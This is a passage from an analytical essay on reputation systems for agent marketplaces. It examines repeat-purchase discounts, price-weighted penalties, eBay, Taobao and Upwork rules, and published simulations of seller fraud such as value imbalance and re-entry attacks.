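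The update for satisfactory purchases applies only when the good scores higher than the offer, and the update for unsatisfactory purchases only when it scores lower, so a seller that delivers exactly what it promised gains no reputation. This may hardly matter for goods with four fuzzy attributes, where exact ties are rare. It matters for an agent buying a stock quote, because the seller can't deliver anything better than the correct quote it offered.

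The value weight helps against value imbalance attacks by sellers in the middle of the scale but much less against highly rated ones, although Gaur and Sharma say that it cancels any benefit of such an attack. A seller rated 0.37 gains only 0.0006 from a purchase of 100 and loses 0.227 by cheating on a purchase of 20,000. But the formula also applies the factor 1 − r to bad purchases, so a seller rated 0.95 loses only 0.018 by the same fraud. With γ at 2, no single fraud of any size can take that seller below 0.85.

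### One market with four buyers and six sellers

The evidence for the 2011 framework is a case study of four buyers and six sellers that Gaur and Sharma computed in MATLAB.

In the first scenario, a buyer with 79 earlier purchases from a seller pays 1,500 and is satisfied. Its own rating of the seller rises from 0.57 to 0.576, and blending this with the other buyers' rating of 0.56 gives 0.572. The second scenario is the purchase of 6,750, with a penalty factor of 3. The buyer has made 45 earlier purchases, so it gives the other buyers' rating of 0.54 a weight of 0.55. This raises the seller's rating from 0.419 to 0.485, just short of the 0.5 it needs to remain reputable. If the other buyers had rated it 0.57, it would have remained reputable. The third scenario is the ballot stuffing described above.

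These calculations illustrate the formulas but don't test them, because they include no sellers who adapt to the rule and no buyer losses. They show very little about the repeat discount in particular, since removing β would change the buyer's own rating of the seller by about 0.0005 in the first scenario and about 0.004 in the second.

Gaur and Sharma also compare their framework with earlier ones in a table of attacks, using verbal judgements based on the shape of the formulas. They rate the value imbalance attack as resolved, re-entry as partly resolved, and collusion between two parties praising each other as minimised. They argue that a seller won't gain by cheating once and disappearing, because losing a hard-earned reputation isn't worth it unless the deal is very valuable. That exception covers the value imbalance attack, in which the seller waits for a very valuable deal before cheating.

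The table's entry for multiple identities is "No inbuilt feasible solution." This limits the repeat discount more than anything else in the table, because β counts purchases by the same pair of accounts. A seller who pays itself once from each of 500 accounts faces no discount. On an open payment network, a colluding buyer would have no reason to use the same account twice.

### The 2016 revision

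Five years later, the same group published a longer version, *Safeguarding Buyers with Attack-Resilient Reputation Parameters* (Sharma, Gaur and Bedi, 2016), which keeps the structure of the update but changes how the price enters it.

They first map prices onto a smaller range, because η quickly approaches 1 at high prices. A buyer agent on x402 has the opposite problem. If prices are in dollars, a one-cent purchase covers only about 0.01 per cent of the remaining distance, even with λ at its maximum of 1 and e at 1.01. Rescaling could fix this too, but the designer would have to choose the range, which determines how much a typical purchase counts.

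The penalty factor is now the sum of a fixed minimum above 1 and a term that grows with the price. A higher price therefore increases the penalty for fraud in two ways, through η and through the penalty factor. The repeat discount still reduces the penalty for cheating a repeat customer.

Sharma and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the penalty, to stop sellers who alternate between honest and dishonest sales. The reasoning is easiest to follow with the 2011 formulas, for sales of equal price and a buyer that relies on its own rating. A fraud multiplies the seller's distance from the top score by 1 + γμ, and an honest sale multiplies it by 1 − μ. The seller loses ground over the two sales only if

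γ > 1/(1 − μ)

With μ at 0.18, the penalty factor γ has to exceed 1.22, which is easy. But a seller that makes two honest sales between frauds shrinks the distance twice, so γ must exceed 2 even when μ is tiny, and 2.7 when μ is 0.18. For k honest sales per fraud, γ must always exceed k. With γ at 2, as in the 2011 examples, a seller can therefore cheat on every third sale while its rating slowly climbs, and a seller that cheats once in 21 sales would require a γ above 20. A fixed penalty factor fails against this con-man pattern because the seller can make more honest sales between frauds.

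The revision also makes the two thresholds rise with the price. This may be its most useful change, and it does not alter the rating update. A seller with a middling rating can then be good enough for a pen drive but not for a laptop. This addresses value imbalance when the buyer decides whom to trust. The thresholds also rise for a cautious buyer and for one that has recently met many dishonest sellers. A patient seller will still pass once it has earned a rating near the top.

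The buyer now has a clearer rule for when to consider new sellers. If reputable sellers make up enough of the offers, the buyer chooses only among them. If their share is somewhat lower, it also considers new sellers, and if it is lower still, it considers everyone except blacklisted sellers. New sellers therefore take priority over known sellers with middling ratings, because those sellers may have cheated before. As a side effect, a seller whose rating has fallen to the middle can gain priority by opening a new account.

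### Filtering other buyers' advice

The revision also filters other buyers' opinions before using them, using formulas from the 2012 paper by Gaur and colleagues. The buyer measures how far each adviser's rating of the seller is from its own, then averages the squares of these distances. The result, m, is the largest difference the buyer accepts. The buyer discards advisers who differ by more than m as dishonest and lowers their standing. The others gain standing, and both changes grow with the price of the purchase.

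Using the buyer's own experience is sensible because it is the one thing colluding advisers can't fake. Earlier filters compared each opinion with the average of all opinions, so they failed whenever most advisers lied.

But the formula is too strict because it compares a distance with a squared distance, and squaring a distance between 0 and 1 makes it smaller. Suppose a buyer rates a seller 0.50 and four honest advisers each rate it 0.55. Each adviser is 0.05 away, which is more than the average squared distance of 0.0025, so the buyer rejects all four as liars. In the 2012 case study, with eight buyers and five sellers, the buyer's own rating was 0.389 and m was 0.0092. After filtering, the advisers' combined opinion was 0.3875, almost the same as the buyer's own rating. The printed formula also omits the absolute value, so a rating far below the buyer's own would pass, though this looks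 like a slip.

Taking the square root of m would fix the arithmetic problem, but the filter would still favour advisers who agree with the buyer, which is the more basic problem. If a seller has started to cheat some customers but hasn't yet cheated this buyer, the customers who give accurate warnings will disagree with the buyer, who would then trust them less.

### Experiments with laptops and pen drives

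Sharma and colleagues built the revised system on JADE, a Java platform for software agents, with 30 buyers and 10 sellers. The goods were a laptop and a pen drive. They compared their system with Tran's and with a 2007 system by Roozmand and colleagues, which rates sellers on quality, price and delivery time.

In the first test, a seller dealt honestly with a buyer ten times and then cheated on every other sale. The frauds lowered its reputation more than the honest sales restored it. The new system did slightly better than the other two for the pen drive and much better for the laptop.

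In the second test, the seller was honest with pen drives and cheated on laptops. All three systems used a penalty factor of 1.8, but in the new system this was only the base. The new system cut the seller's rating sharply after each laptop, while the other two handled the attack poorly. This result follows almost directly from the formulas, since Tran's penalty hardly depends on the price. It is still unclear how the system copes with a seller that knows the rule and chooses its frauds accordingly. The lower bound on the penalty is meant to stop a seller from cheating every second time. Stopping one that cheats every third time takes a factor of 2, so 1.8 is too low unless the price-dependent part makes up the difference.

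In the re-entry test, a seller with a rating of 0.224 needed 39 transactions to regain that rating after abandoning its account and opening a new one. Under Tran's system, a seller at −0.07 gained immediately from the same move, because new accounts start at 0, the middle of the scale. Starting newcomers at the bottom makes re-entry less attractive, but honest newcomers have to make the same climb, which Sharma and colleagues accept. A seller with nothing to lose can still use a new account to cheat each buyer once, on the first sale, and accept being blacklisted.

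To test the filter, Sharma and colleagues gave one buyer nine advisers. Two always told the truth, two told it every other time and five always lied. A filter based on the majority punished the two honest advisers most and rewarded the liars. The new filter reversed this after the first few transactions. By the tenth, some advisers were about to drop out because their standing had fallen too low.

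All of these experiments track ratings, and none reports how much money the buyers lost. None tests the repeat discount either. Sharma and colleagues argue from the formula that the discount handles a buyer and a seller who trade with each other many times to raise the seller's rating, but they don't simulate this. They concede that even with a sound reputation formula, a market still needs to manage and authenticate identities.

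The filter also has a gap when a buyer has never dealt with a seller. The buyer has no experience of its own to compare opinions with, so the system goes back to measuring each one against the average of all of them. Five liars among nine advisers would then outweigh the honest ones again, just when the buyer is deciding whether to make its first purchase.

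## How much less should a returning buyer count than a new one?

A repeat discount can be derived statistically instead of being chosen arbitrarily, as Gaur and Sharma's 0.001 was. Two ratings by the same buyer tend to be more alike than two ratings by different buyers, and the more alike they are, the less information the second one adds.

### The effective number of ratings

Suppose a rating has three parts: the seller's general quality, an effect specific to the buyer, and luck. The buyer's effect may come from its taste, its use for the service or a secret arrangement with the seller. It stays the same each time the buyer rates the seller, while luck changes with every purchase. The correlation ρ between two ratings of a seller by the same buyer is the share of the variation around the seller's general quality that comes from the buyer's effect. It is 0 if buyers are interchangeable and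 1 if each buyer always gives the seller the same rating.

If a single rating has variance v, the average of ratings from n different buyers has variance v/n. When one buyer gives all n ratings, luck averages out but the buyer's part does not, and the variance is v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Those n ratings are therefore only as accurate as

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

ratings from different buyers. Survey researchers make the same correction when they question several members of one household.

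| ρ | 10 purchases by one buyer are worth | 100 purchases are worth | The tenth adds, compared with the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 buyers | 100 buyers | 100% |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

However often a buyer returns, its ratings never count for more than those of 1/ρ one-time buyers. If ρ is 0.5, Seller A's 100 sales to one buyer count as much as sales to about two different buyers, while Seller B's count as sales to a hundred. If ρ is 0, the two records count equally.

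Under Gaur and Sharma's rule, 100 purchases count as about 95, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.0005. With the step of 0.1 from their 2010 example, 100 purchases count as about 24, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.03. The total grows more slowly with each purchase but has no upper limit, so a buyer and a seller can push it as high as they like by making enough purchases.

### How alike are one buyer's ratings?

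The discount depends on the goods. A stock quote is right or wrong, and any other honest buyer would have received the same one, so ρ should be close to 0. Taste matters much more in translation or design work, so ρ should be higher there. An operator can estimate ρ from its own records by looking at sellers whom several buyers have each rated more than once, and comparing how much ratings vary between buyers with how much they vary within each buyer's ratings.

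The timing of repeat purchases also matters. A hundred requests to a web service within one minute all reach the same server in the same state, so they provide little more information than one request. A hundred requests spread over 100 days would show whether the service stays up. In records of real agent payments, the number of distinct days of purchase is the best predictor.

Collusion also raises ρ. Suppose a share c of a seller's buyers are accomplices who always praise it, and the seller satisfies a share q of its honest buyers' purchases. Then

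ρ = c(1 − q)/(c + (1 − c)q)

Suppose 5 per cent of buyers are the seller's accomplices. If the seller satisfies honest buyers 95 per cent of the time, ρ is only 0.003, and 100 purchases by one buyer count as much as single purchases by 79 different buyers. If it satisfies honest buyers only 10 per cent of the time, ρ is 0.31, and the same 100 purchases count as much as about three. For simple data services, then, honest differences between buyers hardly justify discounting repeat purchases. The reason to discount them is that bad sellers have the most to gain from an accomplice.

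### One accomplice can praise for ever

Two colluding accounts can trade with each other as often as they like. Zhang (2011), in *Extensive Experimental Validation of a Personalized Approach for Coping with Unfair Ratings*, uses the term flooding for when an adviser submits a large number of ratings in a short time. Suppose ten honest buyers each report one bad purchase and one accomplice reports 50 good ones. The plain beta formula gives the seller a score of 51/62, or 0.82. Counting only one report per buyer lowers the score to 2/13, or 0.15.

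A newcomer can work out how far to trust one buyer's praise. Suppose a good seller satisfies honest buyers 95 per cent of the time and a bad one half the time, and that one buyer in twenty is the seller's accomplice. Each different satisfied buyer then multiplies the odds that the seller is good by 1.8, so five multiply them by almost 20. Repeated praise from a single buyer can never multiply the odds by more than 12.7. It reaches that peak at the eighth purchase, so a tenth adds nothing.

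After the eighth purchase the odds start to fall, because an honest buyer would probably have had something to complain about by then. After 100 perfect purchases, the buyer's praise is almost worthless. An accomplice can avoid this by staging an occasional complaint, so the fall has little practical use. The ceiling is harder to evade, unless the seller splits one accomplice into many accounts. *E-commerce Reputation Manipulation* describes shopping sites where fake purchases already involve many people who don't know one another.

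More ratings from the same adviser help only a reader who can check them. Wang, Muller and colleagues (2016), in *Is It Harmful When Advisors Only Pretend to Be Honest?*, calculated how much information a series of ratings carries when the adviser may be lying. If the reader can't check earlier ratings and the adviser is no more likely to be honest than not, the adviser can mix truth and lies so that a series of any length is worthless. If the reader can check them all, the adviser can make a series of n ratings worthless only if its chance of being honest is at most 1 in 2ⁿ, which for ten ratings is about one in a thousand.

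TRAVOS, a trust model by Teacy and colleagues, deals with flooding by having the buyer check how its own purchases turned out when the adviser gave similar advice before. The buyer then gives less weight to the adviser's present report if that advice proved unreliable. Zhang points out that a buyer new to the market has no such history with any adviser. An agent that buys one-cent quotes could build one for a few cents, unlike a shopper choosing a laptop.

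### The buyer's own next purchase

The argument reverses for the private estimate. A buyer wants to predict how its own next purchase will turn out, so it needs to learn the part of the rating that is specific to that buyer.

Take the variance of a single rating as 1, so that the buyer's part has a variance of ρ and luck has 1 − ρ. The average of the buyer's own n ratings misses what it can expect next time by a variance of (1 − ρ)/n. A huge number of honest strangers can establish the seller's general quality exactly, but they can't tell the buyer how it differs from them, which leaves an error of ρ. The buyer's own average is therefore at least as good as any number of strangers' opinions once

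n ≥ (1 − ρ)/ρ

One purchase is enough if ρ is 0.5, but it takes nine if ρ is 0.1. So for its own estimate, the buyer needs no discount beyond the one built into the beta formula.

The calculation also shows that α and β in Gaur and Sharma's framework imply very different values of ρ. When honest opinions are plentiful, the buyer should give its own average a weight of n/(n + (1 − ρ)/ρ), which reaches one half at n = (1 − ρ)/ρ. Their α reaches one half after 50 purchases, which fits a ρ of about 0.02. Their repeat discount fits a ρ forty times smaller. If buyers differ as much as α implies, one buyer's hundred purchases should count in a public score as much as one purchase each from about 34 buyers, rather than the 95 that the repeat discount gives.

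### What a returning customer shows

A returning customer supports its opinion of a seller by spending money there again, and marketplaces have gradually given this more weight. According to O'Reilly's *Diplomacy and Feedback*, eBay originally counted several comments from a single user as no more than one point. In February 2008 eBay began to credit repeat transactions, and it planned to recount transactions back to 1996. ChannelX's *Repeat feedback is live on .com* (2008) welcomed the change because a returning buyer, "the ultimate compliment", would now visibly affect a seller's reputation.

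Evidence from Eachnet, a Chinese counterpart of eBay, supports the idea that good sellers keep their customers. *Seller Reputation* (Cai, Jin and colleagues, 2014) uses the complete selling history of 125,135 sellers on the site. Sellers with a longer successful record had more repeat business, even before the site introduced a central feedback system, when buyers relied mostly on their own experience and word of mouth. The repeat business therefore can't simply have followed a public score. Some of the link may be mechanical, though, because a seller with many past sales also has many past customers who could return.

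*中国线上消费品牌指数* (纪, 王 and 黄, 2026), an index of brands sold online in China, scores sales to returning customers alongside the number of buyers and the share of positive ratings. For Apple, the top brand in the first quarter of 2026, returning customers contributed 8.3 of its 100 points, the number of buyers 11.1 and positive ratings 10.5. The index measures sales to returning customers in money, so a large brand scores well partly because it is large.

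Counting every repeat purchase in full can badly mislead a newcomer even if nobody cheats. Suppose 100 buyers try a seller. Half complain once and leave, and the other half buy ten times each and praise every purchase. The seller then has 500 good reports and 50 bad ones, so 91 per cent are positive, but a newcomer still has only an even chance of being satisfied. Counting one report per buyer would give the correct figure of 50 per cent.

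A better measure is the share of first-time buyers who return. For Seller A it is one out of one, which an accomplice could easily arrange. For Seller B it is zero out of a hundred, which casts some doubt on what has so far looked like the stronger record. The zero means nothing if each of B's customers needed only one quote. But if they buy quotes every day and now buy them elsewhere, B has a problem that its perfect ratings conceal. A reputation system could therefore publish both the number of different buyers and the share who came back, among those who have had enough time to do so.

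When buyers leave no rating, some platforms already infer satisfaction from much weaker evidence than a second purchase. According to eBay's *Updates to Feedback*, eBay has since April 2025 given UK sellers automatic positive feedback for tracked orders that arrive on time if the buyer has neither left feedback nor reported a problem within a week. A second purchase is better evidence than silence, because dissatisfied buyers may not bother to complain but will seldom buy again.

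### The rules that marketplaces and researchers have used

Sporas, an early reputation system by Zacharia and colleagues, keeps only the latest rating for each pair of buyer and seller, so a hundred sales to one buyer leave a single rating. In *Promoting Honesty in Electronic Marketplaces*, Zhang (2009) credits the same group with a looser rule that accepts only a limited number of ratings from each adviser in a given period. Zhang adopts such a limit partly because it also helps a buyer keep track of sellers whose behaviour changes.

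eBay's rule since 2008 is of this second type. According to eBay's *Feedback*, an undated tutorial on its Malaysian site, each user can move another member's score by +1, 0 or −1 once a week. The stated purpose is to stop two people from working together to inflate their scores. The Singapore edition of eBay's *Feedback* adds that the transactions must end in separate weeks, which run from Monday to Sunday, Pacific time. The current help page, eBay's *Feedback profiles*, doesn't mention the limit, so eBay may have changed it since.

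The weekly limit lowers ordinary sellers' scores only slightly. In an example from Web Retailer's *eBay Feedback*, a shoe shop with 260,908 ratings had a score of 240,437, about 8 per cent lower, mainly because buyers had bought several items in one week. Repeat trade between the same buyer and seller is infrequent on eBay and Taobao, according to *Reputation in China's online auction market*. But a buyer agent may call the same data service hundreds of times a day, and the weekly limit would discard nearly all of those purchases.

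Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, used several limits at once. Under its general rules, *淘宝规则* (2015), a good rating added one point and a bad one took one away. If a buyer rated the same product several times within 14 days, all the good ratings together added only one point, and all the bad ones together took away only one. A buyer and a seller could add at most six points to each other's scores in a calendar month. Taobao also had separate store ratings, which averaged six months of marks for things like service and speed of dispatch and counted only the first three from each buyer-seller pair each month. According to Passionategeekz's *Taobao and Tmall officially launch a new version of the store evaluation*, Taobao has since introduced a store-wide "real experience score", so these limits may no longer apply.

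Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, goes furthest in favouring repeat clients. It shows clients a Job Success Score, which Upwork's *How is my Job Success Score calculated?* defines as successful outcomes minus negative ones, divided by all outcomes. Upwork counts every 90 days with payment on a contract as an extra job, up to a weight of eight. It normally leaves out contracts without feedback but assumes that a long relationship is a success, since the client keeps paying. A hundred payments from a client in one week still count as one job, so an accomplice would need to keep paying for many months to reach the full weight. A freelancer also gets no score until they have outcomes with at least two clients, according to Upwork's *When will I get a JSS*.

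Upwork says that not having long contracts "does not count against you", but its page *What factors affect my Job Success Score* lists a lack of them among the negative factors. Both can be true under Upwork's formula. A freelancer with three successful jobs and one failure scores (3 − 1)/4, or 50 per cent. If one of the three successes has the full weight of eight, the score is (10 − 1)/11, or 82 per cent. A freelancer with only short contracts loses no points for them, but has no heavily weighted success to offset a failure.

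EigenTrust and PeerTrust, two systems from research on file-sharing networks, treat repeat purchases differently. In EigenTrust, each participant subtracts its bad experiences with each partner from its good ones, replaces negative results with 0 and divides each result by the total over all its partners. The results are shares of a vote and add up to 1. EigenTrust then weights each vote by the voter's own score. Repeat purchases therefore change how a buyer divides its vote but not the size of the vote. If a buyer buys only from seller A, A gets the whole vote after one good purchase and no more after a hundred. If the buyer has also made one good purchase from each of nine other sellers, A's share rises from 10 per cent after one good purchase to 92 per cent after a hundred.

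In a file-sharing network, everyone provides and receives files, so voters can earn scores of their own. Most buyer agents sell nothing, and nobody rates them. EigenTrust handles new participants by giving some weight to a list of trusted participants chosen in advance. In a market where buyers don't sell, that list would decide whose votes count.

PeerTrust averages the ratings from all transactions, weighting each by the buyer's credibility. It doesn't discount repeat ratings, so A and B both get a perfect score. If a seller has 100 good ratings from one loyal buyer and one bad rating from each of ten others, and all the buyers are equally credible, the seller's average is 0.91. The loyal buyer's credibility would have to be a tenth of the others' to bring that average down to 0.5.

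The table shows how many separate buyers the praise for A and B is worth under each rule. In this example, all buyers have equal standing, buy the same product, buy from nobody else and leave a good rating each time.

| Rule | A, all sales on one day | A, one sale a day for 100 days | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta formula, no weights | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Effective number, ρ = 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 100 |
| Gaur and Sharma, if reports were added up | 95 | 95 | 100 |
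| Sporas | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| eBay before 2008 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| eBay, weekly limit | 1 | 15 or 16 | 100 |
| Taobao, 2015 | 1 | 8 | 100 |
| EigenTrust | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| PeerTrust | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Upwork | 1 job, but no score | 2 jobs, but no score | 100 |

For a public score that newcomers read, the limits based on time look like the best compromise because they give some credit to a long relationship, which an accomplice can't build in an afternoon. But a week is far too long a unit for agents that buy every few seconds, and a day would probably suit them better. The limit should also have a ceiling, as Upwork's does, because under eBay's rule two accounts that trade once a week gain 52 points a year indefinitely.

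The table uses fixed records, but a dishonest seller would adapt its purchases to the rule. Choo, Jiang and Yu argue in *COMPARS* that a fair comparison has to test each system against the attack that works best on it. Their program plans an attacker's moves several steps ahead and picks the most profitable action at each turn. Against eBay's rule, an attacker who wants 100 points could use one accomplice for 100 weeks or 100 accounts for one week. The repeat discount makes the first option slow, and the price of a new account determines whether the second is any harder.

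### Should complaints count in full?

Bad-mouthing, the reverse of ballot stuffing, is an attempt to ruin a seller with false complaints. If every complaint counts in full, a rival can file as many as it can pay for, at perhaps a cent each on x402. If repeat complaints count for less, the score may not reflect a real problem that one buyer keeps reporting.

A reputation score can heavily discount a buyer's second and later complaints about the same seller, because honest buyers seldom complain twice. A buyer who has been cheated usually leaves, so a long series of complaints from one account is more likely to come from a rival or from a buyer who is hard to please.

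A loyal customer's first complaint may be the earliest sign that a good seller has started to cheat, and the rules differ widely in how they handle it. Suppose A's only buyer receives a bad delivery after 100 good ones. Under Sporas, the complaint replaces the buyer's earlier praise, so A's whole record is now bad. Under eBay's and Taobao's rules, A loses one point. Gaur and Sharma's discount cuts the penalty by 9 per cent. PeerTrust's average falls only to 0.99. A's EigenTrust score doesn't change, because 99 net good experiences still give A the buyer's whole vote. A complaint from a buyer who is cheated on its first purchase also has no effect under EigenTrust, which raises the buyer's negative result to 0, the same value as for a seller the buyer has never bought from.

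Complaints should therefore be counted separately. Each buyer's first complaint would count in full, however much that buyer has bought, and later ones would count for less. Taobao's 2015 rules came close to this. They counted repeated praise and repeated complaints about a product separately, and the monthly cap of six applied only to points added between the same buyer and seller, so complaints about different products kept counting.

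A first complaint should also weigh more than a first piece of praise. With the same good and bad sellers as before, if one buyer in twenty is an accomplice and one in a hundred is a rival who always complains, a single complaint divides the odds that the seller is good by 8.4. That cancels the praise of three or four different buyers. Accomplices are probably more common than lying rivals, because a seller keeps all the benefit of its own false praise, while ruining a competitor also benefits every other seller. This argument fails where only two or three sellers compete.

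Discounting repeat complaints does little against thousands of attackers who need to complain only once each. In October 2011, as 高 (2011) reported, thousands of small shop owners organised in chat groups to attack large shops on Taobao Mall, including Uniqlo. They placed mass orders, left bad reviews and refused to pay. The day before, the Mall had announced that it would raise its annual fee from 6,000 yuan to 30,000 or 60,000, with refunds for shops that had enough sales and a service score of at least 4.6 out of 5.

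According to Sixth Tone's *Taobao Seller Sabotages Competition, Receives Jail Sentence*, another attacker, Dong Zhichao, hired a student to buy 1,500 items from his main competitor and went to prison for a year. His company checked academic work for plagiarism. Heavy buying can hurt a seller even if no one complains. Under the 2015 rules, Taobao lowered a product in its search results for 30 days if it suspected sham sales. A repeat discount should therefore let the weight of further purchases fall to zero but never below it, so that a rival can't damage a seller by buying from it too often.

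eBay protects sellers from individual buyers in a different way. It assesses them on recorded events, such as orders they cancelled and disputes they failed to resolve, and feedback no longer affects the result, according to eBay's *Seller levels and performance standards*. A seller falls below standard on this measure only if more than 2 per cent of its transactions have such defects and, as eBay's *Global seller performance policy* specifies, they involve more than four different buyers. The rule suits a shop with thousands of customers. It can never apply to a seller like A, however often it cheats its only buyer, and eBay relies on a separate limit on unresolved disputes to catch such cases. With no disputes to record on x402, a public score for agents has to rely on complaints, and a single one may be all the warning the next buyer gets.

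## How should the money at stake set the size of the change?

Most marketplaces give a complaint about a $1,000 loss the same weight as one about a $1 loss, though the larger loss does more harm. A seller can exploit this with a value imbalance attack, in which it earns a good score through small honest sales and then cheats in a large one. Kerr (2007) gives an example in *Toward Secure Trust and Reputation Systems for Electronic Marketplaces*. Under eBay's rules at the time, a seller with five honest $1 sales could use its perfect record to attract a $1,000 order, deliver nothing, and still have 83.3 per cent positive feedback.

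In *ReputationPro*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2013) describe a seller that has delivered 198 SIM cards at $1 each and cheated on two iPhones at about $700 each. Its score is 0.99, but it has delivered only 12 per cent of the goods by value ($198 of $1,598). They also mention real cases, including a Californian fraudster who took more than $300,000.

### What the attack earns

Kerr and Cohen (2009) found in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* that the attack's profit depends on the rating system. They simulated a market with 100 buyers and three types of seller, 250 of each: honest sellers, sellers who cheated at random half the time, and attackers who followed a plan. The market had 1,000 products, most of them cheap. All sellers charged the same price for a product and earned a 25 per cent margin on an honest sale. A cheating seller shipped nothing and kept the whole price.

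Each buyer needed up to five products a day and learned only after 14 days whether a seller had cheated. Every 100 days, newcomers replaced about 5 per cent of the buyers and honest sellers. Kerr and Cohen gave the rating systems favourable conditions, since buyers always reported honestly and every buyer could see every report.

In the value imbalance attack, the seller was honest in small sales and cheated in large ones, but kept the ratio of honest to dishonest sales above a minimum. Other attackers were honest for 45 days, cheated for 15 days before complaints arrived, and then opened a new account. Re-entry attackers cheated from the start and changed accounts whenever their reputation suffered. Attackers with many accounts offered the same goods through all of them.

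The table shows the average attacker's profit as a percentage of the average honest seller's, over the last 500 of 1,000 simulated days. A value above 100 means cheating was more profitable than honest selling. The last column combines all the planned attacks except the one with many accounts.

| Rating system | Random cheating | Value imbalance | Cheating before feedback | Re-entry | Many accounts | Combined |
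|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 122 | 146 | 139 | 5,573 | 332 | 6,765 |
| Beta | 63 | 126 | 59 | 229 | 307 | 288 |
| TRAVOS | 58 | 225 | 74 | 310 | 318 | 613 |
| Yu and Singh | 82 | 200 | 270 | 263 | 492 | 723 |
| Trunits | 0 | 35 | 101 | 292 | 521 | 578 |

The value imbalance attack was more profitable than honesty under every system except Trunits, the only one that made each update proportional to the value of the sale. The attack earned 146 per cent under Tran and Cohen's system, but this is weak evidence about the attack itself, because even sellers who cheated at random earned 122 per cent there. Buyers in that system rely only on their own experience, so they struggle when sellers keep changing. Kerr had expected the system to resist value imbalance because it takes into account the value a buyer receives, but that value hardly depends on the size of the deal.

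The attackers did not need to cheat often. A fraud earns four times as much as an honest sale at the same price, so we can calculate the share of fraud from the attackers' sales and profits. Under the beta system, attackers sold 80 per cent as much as honest sellers and earned 126 per cent as much, so frauds made up about 19 per cent of their sales by value. Under TRAVOS the share was 15 per cent, but the attackers sold 55 per cent more than honest sellers.

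Kerr and Cohen report one run for each combination and say that the results varied little between runs. They did not try to optimise the attackers' settings, so a more careful attacker might earn more, and an attack that fails in this simulation could still work in another form.

### Why TRAVOS did worse than the simpler beta system

TRAVOS, by Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006), refines the beta system. A buyer first uses the beta formula to estimate a seller's honesty from its own purchases. It then calculates its confidence, which is the probability that the seller's true honesty lies within an acceptable distance of the estimate. If its confidence is high enough, the buyer relies only on its own estimate. Otherwise it asks other buyers and gives less weight to reports from unreliable ones.

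TRAVOS's caution about advisers' reports is useful where advisers lie. In Kerr and Cohen's market nobody lied, so the caution only slowed accurate warnings. A buyer that had made many good small purchases from an attacker was also confident enough to stop consulting advisers, so it had to discover the frauds for itself. Since TRAVOS doesn't consider prices, ten purchases at $1 make a buyer as confident about a $1,000 order as ten purchases at $1,000 would. A buyer could avoid this by counting only purchases of a similar size towards its confidence.

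### Trust as something a seller can run out of

Kerr and Cohen developed Trunits, short for "trust units". Each seller has a balance of these units and must place some in escrow with the market operator to make a sale. The number required is the price divided by a constant r. If the buyer is satisfied, the seller gets the units back plus a reward equal to a fraction p of the number it put up. If not, the seller loses the units in escrow.

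In Kerr's example, r is 5 and p is 0.2. A seller with 20 units can make sales worth up to $100 at one time. If it sells something for $50, it puts up 10 units. An honest delivery leaves it with 22 units and a limit of $110, and a fraud leaves it with 10 units and a limit of $50. Five honest sales of $1 require one unit in total and return 1.2, which allows a sale of only $6. To get from one unit to the 200 needed for a $1,000 sale, the seller must make honest sales worth $4,975.

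Escrow also protects buyers while feedback is on its way, because a seller can't use the same units for two sales at once. Weighting feedback by deal value can't do this alone, since even the heaviest penalty has no effect until somebody reports the fraud. In *Properties of Reputation Lag Attack Strategies*, Sirur and Muller (2022) simulated an attacker among 400 users who share their experiences with one another. The attacker did best by dealing honestly, waiting for the good news to spread, and then cheating. When it mixed honest deals with frauds, each honest deal allowed only one more fraud. All deals in their model are the same size, so a seller who could make its honest deals small and its frauds large would do even better.

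Kerr argues that a seller under Trunits always does better to put off cheating. Cheating now gets it the price once and loses it the units, while delivering now earns it a margin and still lets it take the full price by cheating on the next sale. The same reasoning applies to that next sale, so a rational seller never cheats. But this assumes that the seller has goods to deliver and expects another buyer, so a seller who is about to leave the market has no reason to wait.

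Another gap is what Kerr calls surplus trust. A seller that can make only five items a week has no use for the extra trust units it earns. When p is 0.2, five honest sales earn enough extra units to cover one fraud of the same size, so the seller can cheat on every sixth sale without losing regular business. Kerr proposes letting sellers sell their extra units, which pays better than fraud if the price is high enough.

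Trunits did badly against the remaining attacks because a new seller needs units before it can make a first sale. The version Kerr and Cohen tested gave every new account a free starting balance. Re-entry attackers spent it on frauds, then opened another account, and earned 292 per cent of an honest seller's profit. Attackers with many accounts earned 521 per cent, the most that attack earned under any system, without having to cheat. If one honest seller and one attacker with nine accounts offer the same product, a buyer who can't tell them apart picks the attacker nine times out of ten.

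Kerr suggests that new sellers could instead put up a cash bond for a loan of units, or sell through an established broker. Requiring a bond for every sale would be expensive, since each bond must at least equal the seller's cost for the good. If an item sells for $100 and costs the seller $60, a seller who posts a $50 bond makes $40 by delivering the item but $50 by keeping it and losing the bond. The operator can create trust units for free, but someone must be able to block a sale that lacks them. On x402 a buyer pays the seller directly, so the buyer's own software would have to enforce the limit.

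### Six ways to turn a price into a weight

Trunits gives a $100 sale a hundred times the effect of a $1 sale. Other rules reduce the difference or ignore it. Whatever the rule, a seller can often record its trade as either one large sale or many small ones, and it will choose whichever raises its score more.

Suppose a seller has $1,000 of honest trade to record. The table shows how much the seller's reputation gains, as a multiple of the gain from a single $1,000 sale.

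| Weight of a sale at price x | One sale of $1,000 | 1,000 sales of $1 | 100,000 sales of one cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all sales | 1 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Threshold: equal from $1 upwards, otherwise zero | 1 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Logarithmic, log₁₀(1 + x) | 1 | 100 | 144 |
| Linear, added up | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Saturating exponential (Gaur and Sharma) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Escrowed trust units | 1 | 1 | 1 |

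If every sale counts equally, a seller can cheaply build a reputation on small sales and then cheat on a large one, a problem called value imbalance. A minimum sale size excludes the smallest sales, but a seller can then make each sale just large enough to count. In a market where the typical payment is one cent, a one-dollar minimum would also discard most of the evidence from honest sales.

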